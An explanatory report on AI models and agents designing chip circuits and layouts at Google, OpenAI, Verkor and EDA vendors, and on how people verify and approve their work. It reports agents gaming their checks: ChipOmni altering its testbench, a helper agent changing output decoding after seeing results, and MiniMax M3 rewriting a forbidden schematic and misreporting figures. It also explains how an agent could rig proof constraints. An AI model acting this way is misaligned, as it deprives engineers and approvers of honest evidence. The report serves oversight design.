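Google and OpenAI have both included circuits proposed by AI in their accelerators. They have described the changes in some detail, but they have only outlined the checks and said very little about who approved the changes. Most of the described changes are to arithmetic circuits, where software can most easily prove that a change is harmless.

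### AlphaChip's placement of blocks

AlphaChip, Google's first well-known AI tool for the TPU, chose where circuits should sit on the chip but didn't change what they compute. Google researchers described it in 2020. It places components one at a time on an empty grid and learns from a score for the finished layout. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that three generations of TPU used AlphaChip's layouts, and that the tool does in hours what takes people weeks or months. The article calls these layouts "superhuman", which is Google's own assessment.

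Ordinary sign-off checks suit this kind of work. The layout-versus-schematic comparison finds wrong connections, and the timing check finds blocks placed too far apart. If an AI system rewrites the RTL, engineers also need to check the RTL itself, because the later comparisons use it as the reference for a correct design.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, rewrote RTL. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, and other software runs and scores each version. The agent stores the results in a database and bases its next proposals on selected versions.

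For the TPU, the agent proposed a change to the Verilog (a common language for RTL) of a matrix multiplication circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The change removed unnecessary bits, and Google integrated it into a TPU then in development. According to Google DeepMind, such a proposal "must pass robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly.

The announcement doesn't identify these methods or who applied them, though it was presumably TPU engineers. Synthesis software also deletes logic that can't affect any output, so it might have removed the same bits later without an agent. But engineers can read and discuss a change in the RTL more easily than one in a netlist.

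A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In the article, chief scientist Jeff Dean said it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. He may have meant the 2025 change or a newer one. Neither announcement gives the area or power saved. If experienced designers find a circuit counterintuitive, they can't safely approve it just by reading it, so approval depends on the proof that it works.

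### How a circuit can lose bits without changing its results

Suppose a circuit adds two whole numbers that each arrive on four wires. Four bits can hold any number from 0 to 15, so the sum can reach 30 and needs five bits. But if the block that supplies the numbers never sends anything above 7, the sum never exceeds 14, which fits in four bits. The fifth bit is then always 0, so a designer can delete it and the gates that compute it.

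We can prove this without trying any numbers. Call the top bits of the two inputs a₃ and b₃, and the carry from the lower bits c₃. The circuit computes the fifth bit as

(a₃ AND b₃) OR (c₃ AND (a₃ XOR b₃))

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Any number up to 7 has a top bit of 0, so a₃ and b₃ are both 0. Both brackets are then 0, whatever the carry is. This covers all 64 permitted pairs at once.

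Equivalence-checking software, which engineers normally use to compare a netlist with its RTL, can also compare an old version of the RTL with a new one. For a simple circuit it works roughly like this:

1. It connects both versions to the same inputs.
2. It joins each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ. A deleted output counts as 0.
3. It combines these results into a single signal that is 1 if any pair differs.
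4. A solver searches for a permitted input that makes the signal 1. If it proves that there is none, the two versions are equivalent. If it finds one, it reports that input as a counterexample.

The proof depends on the limit of 7. Without that limit, the solver would quickly find 8 + 8, for which the old adder gives 16 and the new one gives 0. The new adder would be wrong for 120 of the 256 possible pairs. If another team later changes the supplying block so that it can send an 8, the adder will fail on 8 + 8, even though nobody has changed the adder and its proof is still on file.

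Most real circuits also store values between clock ticks. If both versions store the same values, the software can match them up and compare the logic in between. If a rewrite changes how many ticks a calculation takes, the software has to compare behaviour over time, which is harder. The solver can also run out of time, especially on multipliers. An approver needs to know whether the software completed the proof, because "no difference found" may just mean that the search didn't finish.

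### Jalapeño and its nine months

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is an accelerator for inference (running trained models). OpenAI unveiled it with the chip company Broadcom in June 2026 and said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months (OpenAI, 2026).

The nine months began with the first RTL, and the architecture dates from late 2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report on OpenAI's conference talk. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team to tape-out in November 2025. The first chips came back from the foundry in May 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026).

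Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work and co-authored AlphaChip, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the old norm was 18 months to two years. If that norm includes architecture work, OpenAI saved less time than the comparison with nine months suggests.

AI was only one reason for the speed. OpenAI credits its models, Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon, and close cooperation between software and hardware engineers. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its own logic across the custom chips it works on. Ho says the team also avoided difficult new technologies such as stacking dies.

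OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom mainly contributed physical design and manufacturing, Infobae reports. OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people. Its engineers asked AI models to analyse, modify or generate parts of the design and then checked the results. They relied heavily on XLS, an open-source tool that turns descriptions resembling ordinary software into Verilog. OpenAI doesn't claim that AI invented the architecture, whereas the start-up Architect Labs says its AI can explore architectures as well as generate the logic.

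### What the percentages measure

OpenAI compared several AI-assisted circuits with versions designed by people. These are the company's own figures:

| Part of the chip | What it does | Claimed improvement | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies 16-bit numbers | 56% | Power, performance and area (PPA), with no breakdown |
| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the products | 21% | PPA, with no breakdown |
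| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10% | PPA, with no breakdown |
| Matrix unit | Multiplies matrices | 10% | Area |
| Vector unit | Performs the same operation on many numbers | 8%, later given as 13% | Area |

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* gives the first three figures as gains in PPA (power, performance and area). A 56% gain could therefore mean a smaller circuit, a faster one, one that uses less power, or some combination. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't specify the exact voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions, which affect both speed and power.

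OpenAI published more about the arithmetic circuits on 18 November 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15%. If that multiplier is the BF16 one, the 56% must include more than area. The newer 13% figure for the vector unit covers only standard-cell area, which may explain why it differs from the 8% OpenAI gave in August. All these savings apply to individual blocks, not the whole chip.

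Cutting a multiplier from two ticks to one also affects the circuits around it, which have to read the result one tick earlier or they will get the wrong value. Even if the new multiplier computes every product correctly, engineers still have to check its connections to the rest of the chip.

### Who checked and accepted the changes

Ho says that OpenAI used standard EDA software for Jalapeño's sign-off checks, because "there's no real alternative today". OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with shortening the "design, measurement, and verification loops" but doesn't explain how the team proved that each new circuit was correct. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the models worked on components that engineers had already optimised, and that the team reviewed the results.

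More is known about OpenAI's work with AMD. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI's models rewrote RTL for blocks of a future AMD GPU without changing its function. Synopsys EDA tools then checked correctness, area and timing. OpenAI claims PPA gains of up to 14% on individual blocks. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*.

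| Project | What the AI proposed | What is known about the checks | Who accepted the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip at Google | Positions of blocks | A score for each layout | Not named |
| AlphaEvolve at Google | A rewritten arithmetic circuit | "Robust verification methods" | Not named |
| Jalapeño at OpenAI | Smaller or faster arithmetic circuits | Review by engineers, standard sign-off tools, tests of finished chips | Not named |
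| OpenAI's work for AMD | Rewritten blocks of a GPU | Synopsys tools for correctness, area and timing | AMD, with no individuals named |

The AMD arrangement has one advantage over the others, which is that the company accepting the change did not build the model that proposed it and bears the loss if the chip fails. OpenAI, by contrast, built the model, designed the chip and had a commercial reason to show that the two worked well together.

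Tests of finished Jalapeño chips offer some reassurance about accidental errors. OpenAI reports that the first samples ran AI models in its laboratory at the planned speed and power. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs there and found that models answered a set of school maths problems about as well as they did on Nvidia chips, although OpenAI supplied all the performance figures. Serious arithmetic errors would probably have lowered the scores. But language models can tolerate small errors, so a multiplier that was wrong for a few rare inputs might go unnoticed.

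Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published who signed the release of its chip, how many signatures it needed, or whether the signers read full reports or AI-written summaries. Ho's remark about standard tools covers the sign-off checks but not release approval. The companies may still have strict internal rules.

Jalapeño's hand-over from OpenAI to Broadcom could also leave a gap between the two companies' approvals. OpenAI could approve the RTL without seeing every later change to the layout, and Broadcom could approve the layout without knowing why a circuit was there. An equivalence check would link the two approvals by testing whether Broadcom's final netlist implements the same logic as the RTL OpenAI approved. A manifest signed by both companies would record the approvals.

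### Why arithmetic is the easiest case

A multiplier has few inputs, and its specification fits on a page: for every pair of numbers, there is one right answer. Checking software can sometimes try them all. The table assumes a test system that tries a billion inputs per second:

| Circuit | Input bits | Possible inputs | Time to try all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP4 multiplier | 8 | 256 | Less than a microsecond |
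| BF16 multiplier | 32 | 4.3 billion | About 4 seconds |
| FP32 adder | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 585 years |
| FP4 dot product of 16 pairs | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

The last two need a proof. A complete proof or an exhaustive test also means that it doesn't matter who wrote the circuit. Suppose an agent added a trojan that changed the product only for one particular pair of numbers. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but the solver would report that pair as a counterexample. A company can accept a small arithmetic circuit from an agent it doesn't fully trust if somebody else controls the proof.

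Few other parts of an accelerator are this simple. A memory controller, for example, responds to long sequences of requests and may have several acceptable ways to order them. Its specification is also partly prose, which a solver can't use as a reference.

Checking even arithmetic is complicated because chips round their results. In a format that keeps three digits, a circuit that adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. If it adds another 0.4, it gets 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A redesigned dot-product block that adds in a different order can therefore fail an exact equivalence check without being faulty. The team then has to decide how much error to allow, and a human needs to approve the limit because an agent could make its design look better by choosing a generous one.

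### What an equivalence proof leaves out

An equivalence proof checks that a new circuit behaves the same way as a reference. If the reference is an old adder that rounds numbers incorrectly, a new adder proven equivalent to it will make the same mistakes. At Hot Chips, OpenAI described its design process as "continuous convergence" that began without a complete specification. That is a reasonable way to explore a new architecture, but each time the intended behaviour changes, the team needs to review the new reference as well as the circuit.

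OpenAI's tests on two small open-source processors show the danger of an incomplete specification. The models scored higher when they designed a processor from a written specification than when they improved an existing one. According to IT之家, OpenAI cautioned that the new designs may have left out performance counters and extra instructions, which did little for the speed score. One of the two processors was Ibex, which OpenTitan uses in its security chip, where a feature that adds nothing to speed may protect against attack.

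Equivalent circuits can also leak different amounts of information. A multiplier could save power by switching most of itself off whenever one input is zero. Its products would still be correct, so an equivalence proof would succeed. But someone who measured the chip's power use might learn how many zeros it was processing, and use that to infer something about a secret model or a user's data. Detecting this leakage requires power simulations or measurements, and a security engineer has to decide how much is acceptable.

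The proof also applies only to the files the software compared. If someone adds a trojan to the finished layout, as Perez and Pagliarini did in their experiment, a proof about the RTL remains valid, but the chip no longer matches the RTL.

The most avoidable weakness is in the setup of the proof. A person or an agent has to tell the software which inputs to permit and which outputs to compare. An agent could leave out a failing output or exclude the inputs that expose its mistake. It could also write contradictory limits, such as requiring a number to be both below 4 and above 7. No input can then meet the limits, so the software may report success for any circuit. Good tools warn about this, but a summary may omit the warning. Approvers should therefore see the list of limits and excluded outputs, and the release manifest should contain the list's hash.

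This will matter more as the same models become able to operate the checking tools. OpenAI and Synopsys are developing a model to operate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. A company using it to rewrite a circuit could have a person write the limits and repeat the proof with another supplier's tool.

### Does a nine-month schedule leave less time for review?

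A shorter schedule could leave too little time for review. If verification takes half of a project, as in Siemens EDA's survey, cutting the project from 18 months to nine reduces verification from nine months to four and a half. Late changes would reduce that time further, and ServeTheHome reports that major changes to Jalapeño arrived up to the day OpenAI froze the RTL.

None of this shows that OpenAI reviewed its chip less carefully. Computers can run many equivalence proofs in parallel, so a team with enough of them can check more in fewer weeks. Changes before a freeze are also normal, including at OpenTitan. A late rewrite of an adder may add little risk if its proof is complete, but a late change to what the chip is supposed to do is riskier because people have to reconsider the tests, the specification and the neighbouring blocks. We don't know how many of Jalapeño's late changes were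 of each kind.

Human review of a chip design is much harder to speed up than simulation, so a company on a short schedule has to set aside time for people to read the parts that no proof covers, such as test modes, keys and connections between blocks.

OpenAI already has a revised version of its chip in manufacture, which delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware suggests that the first version may have had design oversights and says it is unclear whether AI or people were responsible. Revisions are common in the industry, so this one is little evidence of the quality of review. The time between the RTL freeze and tape-out, and the number of people outside the design team who read the final reports in that period, would be more informative. OpenAI could publish both figures without revealing anything about the circuit.

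## AI agents that carry a design to a finished layout

At Google and OpenAI, AI models improved individual circuits within projects that engineers ran. In 2026, several groups gave an agent most of the design flow, from a written specification to a layout. Four of these experiments are documented well enough to compare. Two come from the start-up Verkor, which built the agent Design Conductor. The other two are reported in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026), where agents designed an analogue circuit, and *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), where an agent built a small processor chip.

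| Experiment | What people supplied | What people did later | Main tools and time | Reported checks | Silicon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design Conductor: a processor (March) | 219 words of requirements, manuals, a reference simulator | Stopped the run | OpenROAD; 12 hours | Test programs matched the simulator; timing at 1.48 GHz | None |
| Design Conductor 2.0: an inference accelerator (May) | A one-page brief, papers, a software version | Changed the timing target | Vivado; about 80 hours | Simulation against software; timing at 125 MHz on an FPGA | None |
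| Vibe Tapeout: a data converter (October) | A specification, an older design, standard advice | Nothing that the study counts as intervention | Magic, Netgen, a circuit simulator; 18.9 hours | Design rules, layout against schematic, simulated performance | None |
| ChipOmni: a processor with memory and peripherals (November) | A written specification | Nothing | OpenLane, OpenROAD; 16 sessions | Design rules, layout against schematic, timing at 25 MHz | None |

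Redwood, an accelerator from the start-up Architect Labs, was running on an FPGA by September 2026, but the company had not taped it out. Running a design on an FPGA tests its logic but not its layout for a foundry, because the FPGA supplies its own transistors and wires.

### Verkor's processor and accelerator

Design Conductor's first published design is a processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set. The brief specified the number of pipeline stages, a maximum average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The agent's design reached 1.48 GHz on ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process that no foundry uses to make chips.

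The agent tested the processor by running programs on it and on Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and comparing the results. This exposed several bugs. In one, the processor executed an instruction that it had already fetched but should have discarded after a jump, and wrote a wrong value. The agent traced the fault to its cause.

Krishna and colleagues call the processor Linux-capable and its layout ready for tape-out. They don't report booting Linux on it, and they give no results for the design rule check or the layout-versus-schematic comparison (LVS). They promise to publish the RTL and scripts, which would let outsiders run both checks.

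A review's verdict can understate the concerns the review lists. In one of the agent's own documents, a second instance of the agent reviewed the plan for the multiplier, listed two "major concerns" and concluded "approve with minor concerns".

The developers report that the agent sometimes treated Verilog, which describes circuits that all operate at once, as software that runs line by line. It also once assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. Such mistakes were corrected using timing reports, but this took extra work. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes built a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues expect that experienced architects will still have to guide it.

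Design Conductor 2.0 had a harder task and more freedom, since it chose the architecture itself. Its accelerator, VerTQ, implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data a language model stores about the text so far. Its instructions were to leave out all error handling, so the result is closer to a prototype than a product. The 125 MHz figure comes from placement and routing for an FPGA, and the area of 5.7 mm² in TSMC's 16 nm process is an estimate.

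The test with a complete language model used a context of only 64 tokens (word fragments) because Verkor had too few simulation servers. It would have missed any error that appears only with long texts. Krishna and colleagues suggest that better equipment could allow tests with 32,000 tokens.

Another of the agent's designs, an adder for 32-bit numbers, passed 918,000 tests, about one for every 20 trillion possible pairs of inputs. The agent chose many of the tests to probe difficult cases, which helps, but the paper describes no equivalence proof.

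Verkor describes all this work as fully autonomous, but people changed the instructions partway through three of the four published designs, for example by choosing a different FPGA or a higher clock speed. These are decisions a customer would normally make, not attempts to save a failing design. Verkor selected the four designs from many that it tried, and it doesn't report how many of the others failed.

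The agent sometimes set unrealistic clock speeds, or proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a tool script would have been enough. Krishna and colleagues name human review as the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through speed, power and area before the agent starts. That should produce a better specification, but it doesn't get any more of the finished design reviewed.

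### ChipOmni and its changing tests

ChipOmni built its processor in three steps, from a minimal version to one with memory, a timer and several interfaces. The final layout has 224,181 cells, not counting filler. Seven rounds of routing reduced the design-rule violations from 82,385 to zero, and the layout passed LVS with no errors. These are the most complete physical checks in any of the digital demonstrations, though the chip is thousands of times smaller than an accelerator with a billion cells.

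The functional checks are harder to judge, because one part of the system derived the acceptance criteria from the specification while other parts wrote the design. When the chip's input and output pins kept giving wrong results, the agent changed the boot program, the testbench (the program that tests the design), the processor's pipeline and its interface. Changing a test may fix a bug in the test, but it can also let a faulty design pass, so the approver needs to see what the test required before and after the change.

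Wang and colleagues write that they have not yet systematically evaluated permission limits, safeguards against unintended actions or auditing of the agent's work. They also say the design still needs to be fabricated and tested in silicon.

### How the Vibe Tapeout study worked

Yoshioka's agents designed an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. It works like a balance with a set of weights, each half as heavy as the one before. The circuit compares the input with the heaviest weight, keeps or removes that weight, and moves on to the next. Capacitors serve as the weights, so stray capacitance in the wiring can make one too heavy and distort the result.

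The main requirement was a signal at least 60 decibels (dB) above the combined noise and distortion. The design had to meet it after parasitic extraction, in which software calculates the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires and adds them to the simulation. The process was SKY130, a 130 nm technology whose manufacturing data is public.

Three design agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked in separate sandboxes. A supervising agent sent them standard questions, recalculated their results from the raw simulation data and reran the layout checks, but gave no design advice. If a design agent got stuck, the supervisor could call a helper agent based on a stronger model.

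| | With an older design as reference | Specification only | Specification and a prescribed method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final signal quality (at least 60 dB required) | 63.7 dB | 59.9 dB | 62.0 dB |
| Area | 35,723 µm² | 99,745 µm² | 55,498 µm² |
| Time to sign-off | 18.9 hours | Not reached | 26.8 hours |
| Counted interventions | None | Human advice and a helper agent | A helper agent |

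The agent with the reference design took the circuit to its final checks without human intervention, by Yoshioka's definition. That definition doesn't count the questions at three checkpoints, the area targets, or a designer's advice on arranging the capacitors and wiring, which all three agents received in the same words. Yoshioka argues that all of this help could have gone into the first prompt. That is fair, but the agent still had an expert's notes and a proven design to copy from.

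The simulations leave out electrical noise and random differences between transistors, both of which affect real converters. The design also has no pads for external connections. "Sign-off" here means that one block passed its checks, which is much less than approval to release a chip.

### The false passes

The first false pass came from the most successful of the three agents. It reported 66.99 dB after extraction, comfortably above the requirement, but the correct figure was 57.67 dB. A standard formula converts decibels into the number of bits that a converter really delivers:

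effective bits = (decibels − 1.76) / 6.02

The agent had reported about 10.8 effective bits, and the circuit delivered about 9.3.

The error came from the extraction tool. The wires connecting the capacitors run close to a plate that all the capacitors share, and the capacitance between a wire and the plate changes that capacitor's weight. When the tool extracted resistance as well as capacitance, it treated this capacitance as if it ran from each wire to ground, where it does not alter one weight relative to the others. The simulation therefore left out the effect that was degrading the converter.

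The supervisor's independent verification and a checkpoint question about the effect of the layout exposed the mistake. A new netlist, combining resistance and capacitance from separate extractions, gave 57.67 dB. Recalculating the score from the old simulation data would presumably have confirmed the wrong figure, because the netlist behind that data was faulty. An experienced engineer might also have been suspicious, since the agent had reported 65.99 dB before layout and real wiring rarely improves a converter.

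In the second case, a block of logic passed LVS although it lacked some connections. Yoshioka doesn't explain how, but this can happen in two familiar ways. If an agent leaves the same wire out of both the layout and the netlist, the two still match. Some extraction tools also treat two separate pieces of metal as connected if they carry the same label, so the comparison succeeds even though no current could flow between the pieces on a real chip. A simulation that includes the missing signal would catch the first kind of error, and an extraction that ignores matching labels would catch the second.

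The third false pass was a layout exported without port data, which marks where each named signal enters or leaves a block. The shapes in such a file may all be correct and pass the design rule check, but the next tool cannot distinguish the power input from the clock. The working copy in the design software could still have its ports and pass every check. Someone therefore has to reopen the exported file and run LVS on it, since that is the file the foundry receives.

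Yoshioka credits independent recalculation, repeated verification and the checkpoints with finding all three errors. The count includes only the false passes that somebody noticed, and without a fabricated chip to test, nobody knows whether others remain.

A fourth incident was closer to changing the test itself. Shortly before the deadline, the helper agent reported that the converter designed from the specification alone now reached 61.8 dB. The agent had changed the decoding of the output, using bit weights it chose after seeing the test results. A real chip would need calibration to obtain these weights. The supervisor rejected the pass and used the same decoding as for the other two designs, which left the result at 59.9 dB.

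The supervisor was also an AI agent, and AI reviewers can miss the same errors as the models they review. It helped here mainly because it redid calculations and runs instead of giving an opinion on the design agent's report. A person with a short script could do much of this.

Yoshioka also found plenty of good engineering, although an agent capable of it may still accept a wrong number that happens to meet the target. Once the first agent had the correct figure, it removed one kind of stray capacitance or resistance at a time until it found the cause. It then rearranged the capacitors and predicted 63.9 dB for the new layout, and the simulation gave 63.6 dB.

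### What benchmarks add to the demonstrations

In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how reliably agents succeed, which a single successful demonstration cannot show. They tested three agent designs and four AI models on PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor, with commercial design tools and two timing targets. The agents had to run synthesis, build the layout and make late changes.

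Instructions specific to chip design helped the agents understand individual tasks but did not ensure they completed the whole flow. Many physical design failures came from mismatches with the tools, such as a command that worked in one version or mode but not in another. Among agents that made similar progress, the quality achieved for the time and money spent differed by a factor of up to 141. PicoRV32 is about as simple as Verkor's processor, so a single 12-hour success overstates how well the next run is likely to go.

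*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical design problems. GPT-5.5 scored 73.3% on diagnosing faults from reports and images, but the models were much weaker at operating tools over many stages. Giving agents the working methods of human engineers improved the full-flow results considerably. The ten full-flow designs range from 176 to about 1.5 million cells, far fewer than an accelerator has.

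A layout can get through every stage and still miss its timing targets, so it matters what counts as finished. *OpenLayout* (2026) separately records whether an agent completes each stage and whether the layout meets its timing targets and follows design rules. In *CLOSER-Bench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran standard open-source scripts, without an agent, on three designs. None of the three layouts had routing violations, but two missed their timing targets.

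The most relevant result for approval comes from a pair of tasks in the same study. Three agents first repaired a faulty block that converts data between two widths, and all succeeded in both of their attempts. Each then had one attempt at writing tests for the same kind of block. Zhou and colleagues ran those tests on a correct version and on 17 versions with hidden faults:

| Agent and model | Repairs that worked | What its tests did |
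| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 2 of 2 | Caught all 17 faults |
| OpenCode with Big-Pickle | 2 of 2 | Caught 1 of 17 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4 | 2 of 2 | Rejected the correct version |

The second agent's tests would have passed 16 broken designs. One attempt each is too few to rank the agents. Even the perfect score could come from an agent with a true detection rate of about 84%, which would catch all 17 about 5% of the time. But the results do show that an agent's skill at repairing designs is poor evidence that it can test them well.

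### When one agent writes the design, the tests and the report

In a conventional project, a report that all tests passed usually combines the work of several people. A verification engineer who misreads the specification may notice that the design engineer read it differently. If one agent writes the RTL, the tests and the summary, it can repeat the same misreading in all three, so the tests will not reveal it. The report is then the agent's statement about its own work, even if the agent divided that work among several instances of itself.

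An approver can still get independent evidence without reading every line. The experiments suggest several ways:

- **Protect the checks.** Yoshioka's benchmark for models running on university computers compared protected files before and after each run. One model, MiniMax M3, had rewritten a schematic that it was forbidden to change. In another task the figures in its report did not match the measurements.
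- **Rebuild the design.** Zhou and colleagues take only the agent's source files and run them through clean copies of the scripts, so a setting that the agent altered during the work has no effect on the result.
- **Test the tests.** Someone other than the agent plants faults in copies of the design and counts how many the agent's tests catch.
- **Fix the acceptance criteria early.** If the required score, the test signal and the method of calculation are in the release manifest before work starts, nobody can change the decoding on the last day unnoticed.

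Yoshioka's third checkpoint is also worth copying. The agent has to list anything that could pass the layout checks and still ruin the chip, then investigate each item. The answers come from the same agent, so they can't count as independent verification, but they give a human reviewer a place to start.

Checking an agent's layout takes people who know what to look for. Yoshioka worries that if agents draw the layouts, young engineers won't get the practice that teaches them to recognise a suspicious number. He recommends that universities teach students to find faults in designs, with less emphasis on drawing them.

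### How far deterministic tools limit an agent's mistakes

Many people who build these systems would say that the danger is smaller than it looks. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* that a language model may guess, but it only proposes designs. Conventional software then simulates the logic, calculates the timing and checks the geometry, and it gives the same answer every time. If a check fails, the agent has to try again. On this view, the tools ensure that the finished design is correct, even if the search that led to it was erratic.

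*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) adds that chip design has unusually many checks that a computer can run, including equivalence proofs, timing analysis and circuit simulation. These checks give an agent more rapid feedback than most other kinds of engineering do.

The argument holds when the agent controls neither the check nor the reference. A foundry that runs its own rule file on a layout will find a wire that is too narrow, whether a person or an agent drew it. Verkor's agent did not write Spike, so its processor had to match an outside reference, at least on the programs it ran. A completed proof that a design is equivalent to a reviewed multiplier covers every permitted input.

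Checking a design with a deterministic tool fails when the tool checks something other than what matters. The extraction tool in Yoshioka's study was deterministic and would have produced 66.99 dB every time. A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check can correctly report that two files agree when both are wrong.

Formal proofs have the same limit if an agent writes the property to be proved. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni translate 79 requirements, written in English by experts, into formal assertions. A commercial checker found 78.1% of the results fully equivalent to the experts' versions. Roughly one in five therefore differed from what the expert meant, and a proof of such an assertion would prove the wrong property. In a separate test on 83 designs, ChipOmni's assertions caught 18.3% of deliberately planted faults, which was better than the underlying model's 10.2% but far too low to justify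 approving a chip.

Repeated attempts weaken even a good check. Suppose a check misses 1% of faulty designs, and an agent keeps revising a design that remains faulty in a new way each time. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% after 100 versions. Yoshioka's agents went through their loop tens to hundreds of times. The real risk is lower, because a competent agent usually repairs the fault that a check reveals, but the calculation shows why a pass on the hundredth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

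A company can therefore hold some checks back until the agent has finished, as Zhou and colleagues do with test data and operating conditions. If a held-back check also misses 1% of faulty designs, and its misses are independent of the first check's, the 63% falls to about 0.6%. Each check works this way only once. After the agent sees why its design failed, it can revise the design to pass that check, so the next version needs a new one.

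## What commercial design agents are allowed to do

In these experiments, researchers and developers chose which files an agent could change and which checks it couldn't see. A company that buys a design agent relies partly on limits set by the vendor. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the EDA software market, and in 2026 all three announced agents that can work for long periods without further instructions. The vendors describe the agents' abilities at length but say much less about their limits.

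### What each agent can read, change and run

Synopsys sells its agents under the name AgentEngineer. In a July announcement, Synopsys (2026) described a verification agent that reads the specification, design and existing tests, then divides the work among more specialised agents. According to the Finnish trade article *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi* (ETN), another agent takes over once the RTL is ready and can handle physical design, late engineering changes and the final checks.

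Cadence's agent, ChipStack, mainly writes and verifies RTL. Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) says the agent fixes bugs in the code and refers critical design decisions to engineers. Siemens' agent, Fuse, coordinates tools from RTL generation to sign-off checks, according to Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026).

| | Synopsys AgentEngineer | Cadence ChipStack | Siemens Fuse |
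| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads | Specification, design, existing tests, engineers' instructions | Specification, RTL, results of earlier steps | Design files in the formats of EDA tools |
| Changes | RTL, test plans and tests; placement and routing | RTL, test plans and tests | RTL, layouts or cell-library data, depending on the task |
| Runs | Synopsys' verification and physical design tools | Xcelium for simulation, Jasper for formal proofs | Siemens' tools, and in some workflows other vendors' |
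| Tools that judge the result | Fusion Compiler and other Synopsys tools | Xcelium and Jasper | Questa, Calibre and other Siemens tools |
| Records | Synopsys recommends a trail for every autonomous step | Cadence calls the agent's environment auditable | Siemens relies on Nvidia software for auditability |
| Left to people | "Crucial approval checkpoints" | Oversight, critical design decisions, "final signoff" | Setting the goal; no specific approval named |

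The vendors don't say in these announcements which events the logs contain or whether anyone can delete entries. AgentEngineer and ChipStack can each write the RTL and its tests, so one misreading of the specification could affect both.

The clearest statement about approval comes from Anand Thiruvengadam, an executive director of product management at Synopsys, who said in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) that "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven". But Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer* describes the checkpoints as configurable, so customers can presumably choose where an agent has to stop. A buyer should ask whether anyone can switch off the pre-tape-out checkpoint. Cadence's "final signoff" could mean either the automated checks or the human decision.

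Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* lists a manufacturing agent whose tasks include preparing mask data, which happens after tape-out. The people who approved the layout have not approved what this agent does to it, so the foundry or mask maker needs its own approval step.

Siemens' main example shows how much a customer might delegate. An engineer asks the agent to characterise a cell library, which means simulating how quickly each standard cell switches and how much power it uses under different conditions. The engineer adds, "I am going to bed and will not be available to answer any questions." The agent then finds and fixes problems alone, and Siemens' simulation tools check each step.

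The later timing check relies on the library files this agent produces. If the agent resolves a problem by recording a delay that is too short, the check may pass a chip that is too slow. Before anyone uses the library, a person should have a sample of cells simulated again with settings the agent didn't choose.

These products are still new. Cadence planned to give early customers access to ChipStack's autonomous features in the second half of 2026. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys planned to make the platform generally available by the end of the year. According to ETN, more than 50 customer projects already use Synopsys' technology.

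### Why the autonomy levels are not comparable

Synopsys and Cadence both rate their agents on a scale from 1 to 5, like the one carmakers use for self-driving cars. But each company wrote its own scale, and Siemens doesn't use numbers at all. The table combines Tom's Hardware's account of Cadence's scale with two accounts of Synopsys' scale, from Nenni (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering*, and from Synopsys' *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*:

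| Level | Synopsys | Cadence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An assistant helps engineers use the software | AI optimises a design |
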